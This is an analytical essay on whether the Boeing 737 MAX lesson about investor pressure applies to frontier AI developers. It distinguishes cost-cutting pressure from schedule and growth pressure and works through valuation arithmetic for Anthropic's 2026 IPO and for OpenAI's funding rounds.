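# Does the Boeing lesson apply to frontier AI companies? Growth pressure and cost-cutting pressure compared

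## What happened at Boeing and what lesson is drawn from it

Boeing is an American aircraft manufacturer whose only large competitor in passenger jets is the European company Airbus. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Economists, journalists and legislators have since argued about how much pressure from investors contributed to the crashes. A common conclusion is that managers who focus too much on the share price can weaken safety, even at a company whose products kill people when they fail. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied this warning to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

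Several of these companies now answer to stock market investors. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and xAI is part of the listed company SpaceX, while OpenAI is still private. Whether the Boeing lesson applies to them depends on what went wrong at Boeing. Popular accounts tend to confuse two pressures that had different sources and would have needed different remedies.

### The aircraft and the crashes

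In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first saw little threat in it. James Albaugh, who ran the commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011 that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and that the right answer was probably an all-new small airplane toward the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By July Boeing had changed its mind about putting new engines on the 737. American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and committed to 100 737s with new engines. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),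 the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The new engines were larger than the old ones, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. An aircraft that pitches up too far stalls, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage registered too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail and pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

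Boeing had meanwhile promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that must approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, required this training. Southwest came to hold 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at risk. The program's chief engineer told committee staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

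The promise affected how Boeing presented the software. In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

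Boeing had evidence of the danger by then. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018 included the finding. Boeing told the committee it had no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, though the rules did not require it to.

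The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

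### Pressure to spend less and pressure to be on time

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report sometimes reads like a prosecution. But much of its case is harder to dismiss than its language, because it rests on Boeing's own emails, slides and survey results and on interviews with the managers concerned.

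The staff blamed the crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by management, and weak FAA oversight. They discussed financial pressure under the heading "production pressures", which they attributed to the need to compete with the A320neo. The House committee used that heading for everything from reduced test hours to factory overtime. It is too broad for a comparison with AI developers because it covers both cost-cutting pressure and schedule pressure. Cost-cutting pressure is investor demand for higher profit or cash flow from roughly stable sales, which a company meets mainly by spending less. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish or release a product by a date, whatever financial demand lies behind it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a bigger budget would have helped. It would relieve cost-cutting pressure, but schedule pressure can persist until someone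 moves the date.

Some of the evidence is plainly about cost. In 2012, Boeing reduced the program's cost by cutting 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from an engineering simulator. Boeing persuaded the FAA, partly by citing the expense, to exempt the MAX from a crew-alerting system that had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. The system ranks simultaneous warnings for the pilots, and the committee thought it might have reduced the confusion on both flights.

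Other evidence is about the schedule. From 2012 senior managers kept a countdown clock in the conference room where they reviewed the program. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager, told investigators that the clock was an "excitement generator" and that "the value of a day" was one of the program's mantras. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to schedule.

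The pressure continued on the factory floor. In June 2018, Boeing had thousands of orders and was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton plant near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 program that month to report that the workforce was exhausted and 38 unfinished airplanes were standing outside. He later urged a temporary halt, but Boeing did not slow the line until after the second crash. The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either accident. They do suggest what type of pressure Boeing was under, because a company that has its workers do overtime weekend after weekend is spending money to get aircraft out sooner.

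The two pressures conflicted at least once. In May 2018, a Boeing employee working on the MAX training simulators complained that managers were pushing ahead despite a long list of defects and failed to see that "a delay would be less costly" than continuing. When Congress published the messages, Boeing replied that the simulators worked properly and that the messages dated from early in the simulators' service life.

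More often, growth pressure and cost pressure were both present. Engineers wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a calculation of the aircraft's speed from independent data that can also reveal a failed angle sensor. The larger 787 already had it. An engineer who had argued for the system later told a Senate committee that upper management stopped the work "over cost and training concerns", and a 2013 email confirms the worry that it would endanger Boeing's promise that pilots would need no simulator training. That promise was a selling point against Airbus. The committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that the sensor had failed, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

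In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, about undue pressure. More than 520 people took part. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had experienced it, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, instead cited the finding that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. The survey also found that 90 percent felt comfortable raising it with their managers. Respondents' comments identified eight issues, of which the committee quoted high workload, schedule pressure and confusion over holding two roles. None of these is a direct demand to save money, but budget cuts may contribute to a high workload.

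### The buybacks and the objection from rivalry

The best-known part of the Boeing story is about cash that left the company, and understanding it requires a few financial terms. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. A company can pay this money out to shareholders through dividends, which are payments on each share, or through buybacks, in which it buys its own shares. A buyback leaves fewer shares, so each remaining share is a claim on a larger part of the profits and its price tends to rise.

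In the first quarter of 2019, for example, Boeing generated $2.79 billion in cash from operations and spent $0.50 billion on capital investment, leaving free cash flow of $2.29 billion, according to company results reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe. It paid $1.2 billion in dividends and bought back $2.3 billion of shares, so shareholders received about one and a half times the free cash flow.

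In The American Prospect in 2019, William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç added up Boeing's buybacks and dividends from the start of 2013 to March 2019. Buybacks were $2.8 billion in 2013 and $9.0 billion in 2018, and totaled $43.1 billion over the whole period, or 104 percent of profits. Dividends took another $17.4 billion. The House committee's report takes these totals from Lazonick and Sakinç, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Other records are consistent with the buyback total. Boeing's 2016 annual report lists $7 billion of repurchases, which matches their figure for that year. Barchart's *Boeing Company (BA)*, a table of financial data, lists $2.65 billion for all of 2019, which would put the total for 2013 through 2019 at about $43.4 billion.

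Rivalry with Airbus may have been enough to produce the MAX, even without the buybacks. Airbus had a re-engined jet on sale, Boeing's most loyal customer was leaving, and a new airplane would have arrived years too late to win it back. Boeing was also in poor shape to develop one, because the 787 had come in three years late and $25 billion over budget. The aerospace consultant Scott Hamilton told Fortune that in 2011 "their hand was forced". The dates also support this view. Boeing stopped buying back shares in 2009 and resumed only in 2013, so it spent the $43 billion on buybacks after it had decided to re-engine the 737.

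Lazonick and Sakinç put the extra cost of an all-new aircraft at $7 billion, about what Boeing later spent on buybacks in an average year. Boeing had spent $11.0 billion on its own shares between 2004 and 2008, when, in their view, the need for a replacement was already clear. By this argument, the company had few options in 2011 because it had not invested earlier. They did not say that buybacks displaced the new airplane, and left that question for further investigation.

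A better reply accepts that competition can explain why Boeing re-engined the 737, but not why MCAS relied on one sensor or why Boeing did not tell pilots about it. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Boeing could therefore have built a re-engined 737 without the fatal features, and that plane very probably could have competed with the A320neo.

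Rivalry and the deadline it created explain the kind of aircraft Boeing built, while the flaws came from a mix of cutting costs, keeping to the schedule and protecting a promise to customers. How far the lesson applies to AI companies depends on how much each of these contributed. If cost-cutting did nearly all the damage, the lesson barely applies to companies that raise and spend money on a vast scale, but if schedule pressure did a large share, those companies are as exposed as Boeing was, and perhaps more so.

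### The lesson as a chain of five links

Lazonick's general lesson is that the people at the top of such companies are there "to maximize shareholder value" and do not see this as a problem. He said so in an interview quoted by INET, a research institute that funded his work. His statement leaves out most of the steps by which investors can end up endangering passengers. The full argument has five steps: what investors reward, how the reward reaches managers, what managers squeeze, which checks fail, and who bears the loss.

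Boeing's share price rose to 6.7 times its starting level between January 2013 and March 2019. Boeing received many orders for the MAX in the same years that it bought back shares, so we cannot tell from the price alone whether investors were paying for the orders or the buybacks.

Managers received the reward through their pay. According to The American Prospect, Muilenburg received $95.9 million from 2015 through 2018, 51 percent of it in stock options and stock awards, while his salary never exceeded $1.7 million a year. From 2014, Boeing tied a significant part of its top executives' long-term pay to shareholder return, measured against 24 other companies. Teal also received stock after the first flight as a reward for punctuality.

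Managers cut back on testing, training and optional safety features. Colleagues and superiors then had several chances to stop them. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight, but Boeing's test pilots discounted them, and the House committee found that these concerns never reached the FAA. Pierson escalated the factory's problems to the board of directors, and by his account no member replied.

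Passengers and crew suffered first. Shareholders lost heavily later, but they gained in the months between the two crashes. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's market value rose by $56.5 billion, or 31 percent, from 17 December 2018 to 8 March 2019, two days before the second accident.

Internal documents provide detailed evidence of the cost-cutting pressure and the failed checks. The evidence connecting executive pay to particular engineering decisions is weaker, because Lazonick and Sakinç inferred that connection from the size of the payouts and the design of the pay packages. Anyone applying the lesson elsewhere should expect this connection to need the most argument.

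### The lesson applied to AI

The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (July 2024), a short article from the US advocacy group, is an early and explicit application of the Boeing lesson to AI. It presents Boeing as an example of profit overriding safety and argues that large AI companies face the same temptation, with their leaders' personal legacies at stake as well as money. It suggests that executives probably mean what they say about safety but take shortcuts "when launch dates and expectations are looming", and that shortcuts meant for one occasion become habits. As evidence, it quotes a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The argument relies on schedule pressure, the part of the Boeing story more likely to apply to AI companies, and not on buybacks or budget cuts.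 The article offers no evidence on whether investors set the launch dates.

Others have made a similar argument without mentioning Boeing. In 2026 Futurism quoted the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, who expected AI companies to find it much harder to slow the release of new models once index funds and retirees owned their shares. Roose was describing how pressure from investors reaches managers, which is the step that the Boeing evidence supports least.

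Critics of the comparison usually raise four differences. The most basic is that investors value AI developers for growth, whereas they valued Boeing for margins and cash. Growth pressure is investor demand for fast-rising revenue and capability, and it arises when a company's valuation depends on its expected future size. Such a company can run at a loss for years if its investors expect it to grow, so an AI developer has less reason than Boeing to cut spending on tests, but possibly more reason to rush them.

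A stock-market listing may also change less than the Boeing story suggests. Private AI companies raise money in funding rounds, selling new shares to selected investors at a negotiated valuation. A company that hopes for a higher price in the next round already has to please investors. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, would add to this existing pressure. Roose acknowledged this, saying that slowing down was "already going to be hard" given the sums the companies had raised.

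Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before the MAX could carry passengers, but no agency certifies frontier models in that way. The Center for AI Policy argued that this difference makes the AI case look worse, because the FAA failed as a check on the MAX but at least existed and could be fixed.

The last difference is the size of the safety budget. AI developers spend most heavily on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs their models. If safety work takes only a small share of the total, an executive would save little by cutting it. But a company in a hurry might still skip a safety test that costs almost nothing, because the test can delay a release by two weeks.

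## Why investors reward margins at a mature firm and growth at an AI developer

A company may skip a safety test to save money or to save two weeks. Investors value these savings differently because of how they price the whole company. In principle, that price, called a valuation, is what the company's future cash is worth today. The calculation differs greatly between a company that has mostly finished growing and one that might be fifteen times larger in ten years.

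### A mature company

Suppose a company's free cash flow will be C next year and will then grow at a steady rate g for ever. Investors want a yearly return of r, known as the discount rate, and they set it higher for riskier companies. Next year's cash is worth C/(1 + r) to them now, the following year's is worth C(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2, and so on. As long as r is larger than g, the endless series adds up to a simple expression for the company's value V:

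V = C / (r − g)

Boeing roughly fit this description before the second MAX crash. It generated $13.6 billion of free cash flow in 2018. With illustrative inputs of $14 billion for C, 9 percent for r and 3 percent for g, the formula gives $14 billion ÷ 0.06, or about $233 billion. The stock market valued Boeing at about $239 billion on 8 March 2019.

If managers then cut costs enough to raise C by 10 percent, V also rises by 10 percent. Saving $1.4 billion a year makes shareholders about $23 billion richer, but a one-year saving adds only about $1.3 billion. Investors therefore reward cuts that look permanent, such as a smaller engineering staff or a shorter test program for every new model.

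Growth also raises the value of a mature company. Raising g from 3 percent to 3.5 percent would add 9 percent to the value, almost as much as the cost cuts. But managers can order a budget cut, while a company that already shares its market with a single large rival would find it hard to grow half a point faster forever.

The formula can also fail to account for safety. A cut that makes a disaster more likely should lower the cash investors expect or raise the return they demand, but only if they know about the added risk. Investors in 2018 could count the money Boeing saved but had no way of knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, so they could not tell a dangerous saving from a safe one.

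Boeing's financial targets and executive pay matched this arithmetic fairly closely. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told investors to expect between $17.0 billion and $17.5 billion of cash from operations that year, up from $15.3 billion in 2018. Executives' annual bonuses depended on free cash flow, earnings per share and revenue, and part of their long-term pay depended on shareholder return. The revenue measure rewarded growth, but the others gave executives several ways to earn more by spending less.

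### A company valued for its growth

The mature-company formula fails for a company growing faster than r, because the series then has no finite sum. Investors usually deal with this by imagining the company at a later date, when its growth has slowed, and working backwards:

V = R(1 + g)^N × m × M / (1 + r)^N

R is today's yearly revenue, g is now the growth rate during the years of fast growth, and N is the number of those years. At the end of them, m is the profit margin and M is the price investors will pay for each dollar of profit. Dividing by (1 + r)^N converts the company's later price into today's money.

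Anthropic, for example, had revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by its preliminary count, so R is about $67 billion a year. The other inputs are illustrative: growth of 50 percent a year for five years, a profit margin of 30 percent at the end of that period, a multiple of 20 times profit and a discount rate of 12 percent a year. After five years, revenue would be $509 billion and profit $153 billion. The company would then be worth $3.05 trillion, which discounts to about $1.7 trillion today.

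| Change to the example | Value today | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 trillion | |
| Growth of 40 percent instead of 50 | $1.23 trillion | −29% |
| Fast growth ends after four years instead of five | $1.29 trillion | −25% |
| Later multiple of 15 instead of 20 | $1.30 trillion | −25% |
| Later margin of 27 percent instead of 30 | $1.56 trillion | −10% |
| Revenue runs one quarter behind throughout | $1.57 trillion | −10% |

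Such calculations are common. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, provides a calculator that values Anthropic from its 2028 revenue, its profit margin and a multiple of profit. The weakness of these calculations is their inputs, which Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion*, argues matter far more than the mathematics. He adds that nobody can forecast such a company's cash flows the way one might forecast an electric utility's.

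The multiple alone leaves much room for disagreement. It is shorthand for the mature-company formula, applied once growth has slowed. If all profit is cash, a multiple of 20 means that the discount rate, r, exceeds long-run growth by five percentage points. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) assumes a discount rate of 12 percent and long-run growth of 3 percent, a gap of nine points. That gap would reduce the multiple to about 11 and the value in the example to about $960 billion.

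In this example, one more point of growth adds almost exactly as much as one more point of margin, a little over 3 percent. Growth appears to matter more in the table because the 40 percent case takes away ten points of growth, while the 27 percent case takes away only three points of margin.

Another reason growth dominates is that estimates of it vary much more than estimates of margins. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in October 2026. As the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026), he assumed an operating margin of between 27 and 28 percent and revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036. His estimates for that revenue ran from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, a far wider range than is plausible for margins.

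Another reason is that the growth formula leaves out the company's current margin. The margin m is the one expected in five years, and a saving made today affects it only if investors take the saving as a sign of what the company will later earn. Suppose each of the two example companies permanently saves $1 billion a year. The mature company gains about $17 billion in value and the growth company about $15 billion, but this is a 7 percent increase for the mature company and less than 1 percent for the growth company. A chief executive trying to raise the share price would therefore gain little from cutting costs at the growth company.

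The next year or so of growth matters a great deal because later growth multiplies the revenue the company has already reached. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated what a buyer would earn over ten years after paying $2 trillion for Anthropic, assuming that revenue after next year grew at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. The buyer would earn between 2.2 and 4.5 percent a year, less than from US government bonds, if next year's revenue were about $82 billion, and between 11.4 and 13.9 percent if it were $193 billion.

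Investors may not do this arithmetic at all. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran repeated his view that the market would price Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as the annualized run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), without valuing them. If he is right, managers have even more reason to care about sales in the next few months, because a successful release can raise the run rate almost at once.

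### What a delay costs

Growth pressure turns into schedule pressure only if lost time is hard to recover. In the table, falling one quarter behind costs 10 percent because the fast growth still ends on the original date, so the company gets one fewer quarter of it. Investors should expect this if a rival takes the customers in the meantime or the market fills up.

If the growth starts three months later but lasts as long as before, the company still reaches the same size, and its value falls by only about 3 percent because its profits arrive later. If customers hold their orders until the product arrives, revenue returns to its old path and the loss is even smaller.

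So in this example, the same delay could cost Anthropic's shareholders about $170 billion, $50 billion or almost nothing, depending on what customers and rivals do. The most pessimistic assumption gives a loss of about 1.5 percent, or $27 billion, for a two-week delay. Even that overstates the cost of holding back one model for two weeks, because sales of the company's existing products would continue and probably grow.

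Some evidence favors the costlier assumptions. In *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026), Campbell Hutcheson, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, said that AI companies' revenue growth often depends on being first to reach some level of capability, citing ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Paying a premium to get there first can therefore be rational, he said. Hutcheson was talking about the price of compute, but the reasoning applies equally to the time a company spends on tests.

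A delay does more harm to a fast-growing company, but a mature company with an impatient customer can face a deadline just as pressing, as Boeing did in 2011.

### Slower growth and the fall in Anthropic's expected price

Anthropic's results illustrate the growth investors had become used to. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 (Mawson, 2026, *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks*). In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. By August, some of the company's backers expected it to go public at $2 trillion or more (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion valuation*).

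On 14 October Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue had risen 45 percent in the third quarter, a pace that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But revenue had grown 144 percent in the second quarter, and some attendees were disappointed. Vinn and Sen (2026) reported in *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, attendees were now discussing a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Weinberg described the same reaction among attendees in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*.

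An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in 杨's *Anthropic估值预期承压*, said Wall Street had probably hoped for an annualized run rate of at least $80 billion, rising above $105 billion by the end of the year. Four times the third quarter's revenue is only $67 billion, though a run rate based on the latest month would be higher because the company is growing so fast.

A fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion cuts the company's value by a quarter. In the growth formula, with the other inputs unchanged, this happens if investors lower their growth forecast from 54 to 46 percent a year, or if they keep that forecast but lower the later multiple from 20 to 15, as they might when they become less willing to buy AI shares in general. The price alone doesn't show which happened, so the evidence has to come from the timing of the fall and from what investors said.

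The timing of the October fall suggests that growth was the cause, and the investors Reuters spoke to also pointed to growth. But a sell-off in technology shares was already under way. Shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell sharply the day after the meeting, and two energy-related companies had recently delayed or dropped their own listings. The investors also had a reason to talk the price down, since they were about to buy.

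Not everyone accepted the lower figure, either. More than a week after the meeting, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) noted that Bloomberg was still reporting talks at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) pointed out that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked Anthropic down by only about 4 percent on the third-quarter news. He thought the drop was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period compared with its rivals' models.

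In November, the general market mood clearly drove down the valuation being discussed for Anthropic's IPO. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, and the valuation dropped from $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026), which summarizes reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* also relays the Journal's report that the sell-off had frightened key investors.

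The price then recovered, and on 18 November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Anthropic had published no new quarterly results since the sell-off, so market sentiment alone had apparently moved its expected value by about $200 billion in each direction within two weeks.

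The slowdown in growth therefore explains at most a quarter of the value that investors once talked about, and probably much less. The prediction markets' 4 percent is likely too low, because it excludes what traders had already guessed. Market sentiment is also hard to separate from views on AI companies' prospects. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Damodaran argued that investors may be starting to distinguish between companies that build data centers, those that supply them and those that sell AI products, instead of marking them all up or down together as they used to.

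### Evidence that margins already matter

Investors considered Anthropic's profits as well as its growth. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent in the first half of 2026 and free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. These figures come from its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO. The adjusted margin excludes certain costs, mainly the shares that Anthropic gives its employees.

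Anthropic's third quarter was worse. Revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion, by the company's revised figure, but the adjusted operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company, in its amended filing, mostly blamed compute bought at short notice. Its costs also included $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations.

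After Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote Bank attributed the fall from $2 trillion to a shift in attention from "revenue growth alone" to the spending needed to sustain it (Inquisitr, *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion required a path to after-tax profits of at least $100 billion a year.

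Comparing Anthropic with Palantir, a software company, also suggests that investors don't pay for growth alone. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the venture investor Tunguz estimated that in May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at 17 times its expected revenue for the next twelve months. They valued Palantir at 49 times, although Tunguz expected it to grow by 62 percent and Anthropic by 165 percent. He attributed the gap partly to Anthropic's need for capital and to doubt about whether it would become a high-margin software business or something closer to a utility.

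In June 2026, when Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, PitchBook's Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that price. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. With a gross margin below 35 percent, he put fair value at only $180 billion to $290 billion, which is 70 to 81 percent below the funding round's valuation.

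Margin explains only part of that fall, because Rolfes's low-margin case also assumes 2030 revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion, less than half of what the $965 billion price requires. At the midpoint of each range, lower revenue cuts the value by 56 percent, and the weaker cash margin cuts the remainder by 46 percent. If the company hit its revenue target and missed only on margin, it would still lose roughly half its value. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors in AI companies don't care about costs.

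How close Anthropic is to the 35 percent line depends on how one calculates gross margin. Tunguz told Shao that the third-quarter results implied a healthy 85 percent, but that figure subtracts only the cost of serving customers, not training or research. Rolfes subtracted all compute spending from revenue. By his method, Anthropic's margin was still above the line but fell from 52 percent in the second quarter, when it spent $5.6 billion on compute, to 42 percent in the third, when it spent $9.9 billion.

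AI developers are therefore already under some cost pressure. Unlike Boeing's, it falls on compute, the cost that reduced Anthropic's margin. Managers who wanted to raise the margin would look first for cheaper computing, and Anthropic has begun to sign long contracts to get it. Growth also caused much of the decline. About half of the third quarter's compute bill, some $5 billion, was for short-term capacity, which the company buys when customers or researchers need more than it has reserved. An executive can defend that spending to investors as a cost of growing faster, which a Boeing manager whose program ran over budget could not do.

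### Jensen's argument about overvalued shares

The arithmetic so far explains why investors want speed, but not why managers would take a risk that is bad for those investors. If a rushed release might cause a disaster that ruins the company, shareholders who understood the risk should want the test.

In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), written after the energy company Enron collapsed, the economist Michael Jensen called a company's shares overvalued when the company could not, except by luck, perform well enough to justify their price. Managers of such a company cannot meet the market's expectations by running it well. They can admit this and let the price fall, probably losing their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, or they can try to make it look as if the company is meeting those expectations.

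Jensen thought most would try, and that their methods would get worse. They would buy other companies with their overvalued shares, spend cheap capital on risky projects that excited investors, and eventually manipulate the accounts. He estimated that Enron was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at about $70 billion. Its managers destroyed that $30 billion in trying to defend the $40 billion of excess valuation. He thought paying managers in shares does not help, because it gives them more reason to protect the price.

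A made-up example shows why such managers gamble. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion but its shares are priced at $200 billion. A risky project has a one in four chance of making the company worth $200 billion and a three in four chance of leaving it worth $40 billion. The project would lower the company's value to $80 billion on average. But it is the only way to justify the current share price, so a manager who expects to lose the job when the price falls may well take it.

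Releasing a product before it is ready could be a gamble of this type. Jensen was writing about wasted capital and fraud, so applying his argument to safety extends it. The extension seems reasonable where an accident would mostly hurt outsiders, because the company would then bear only part of the harm if the gamble failed.

Whether his argument fits AI developers depends first on whether their shares are overvalued, which nobody can establish yet. At a valuation above $1.41 trillion, buyers of Anthropic's shares were paying more than $40 for each dollar of the past year's revenue. Ritter found only 14 such cases among 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024, and on average they did worse than the market. Damodaran, however, valued the shares at almost exactly the IPO price. The research company Morningstar valued them at $92, above the $83 buyers paid, with a pessimistic case of $25 and an optimistic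 one of $188. With estimates that far apart, investors cannot tell whether the company is overvalued or undervalued, and its managers probably can't either.

Jensen's managers know, or at least suspect, that they can't deliver the results that would justify their share price. Managers who sincerely expect revenue of $1 trillion may rush just as much, but because they believe the growth formula and think losing a quarter will hurt them badly. Jensen's remedy was for boards and executives to tell investors early that a price was too high, which won't help if they believe the price is fair.

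Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute. This could be the overinvestment that Jensen described, or it could be a response to repeatedly running out of capacity and having to buy more at a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

Comparing companies may eventually be more useful. In June 2026 Rolfes put Anthropic's valuation at about 20 times its annualized revenue, OpenAI's at between 26 and 34 times and xAI's at 78 times, although the last figure came from xAI's merger with SpaceX rather than a sale of shares. A high ratio does not prove overvaluation, since a smaller company may have more room to grow. But if Jensen's mechanism operates in the industry, the companies with the most growth still to deliver and the least chance of delivering it should make the riskiest decisions.

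Boeing fits his definition better than his explanation. Its shares were overvalued on 8 March 2019 because the price assumed that the MAX was a sound aircraft. But the decisions that made it unsound came years earlier, when the shares were far cheaper, and there is no good evidence that the managers who made them were defending a price they knew to be too high.

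## How investor pressure reaches AI developers before and after a stock-market listing

Investors can press an AI developer for growth even when it has no daily share price. Boeing's managers could watch the company's price change every trading day, while a private developer gets a new official price only when it sells shares, perhaps two or three times a year. But private developers depend on outside money much more than Boeing did, and the people who supply it can press for growth through the price of each funding round, conditions on payment, the shares that staff own and long contracts for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic were both under heavy growth pressure in 2025 and 2026, while they were still private.

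### The price of each funding round

In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) cited growth in run-rate revenue from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue above $47 billion.

Run-rate revenue had therefore risen about ninefold while the valuation rose only fivefold. Investors paid about 37 times run-rate revenue in September and 21 times in May. If Anthropic's sales had only doubled, the May multiple would have valued it at about $205 billion, little more than in September, so the company had to grow very fast just to keep its valuation from stalling.

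Private investors get forecasts, much as stock analysts do. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had told investors its annualized revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion annualized, so it had almost met that forecast two years early.

OpenAI had a harder time raising money in 2026. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September investors proposed a new round at $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). It then sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected to the price (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

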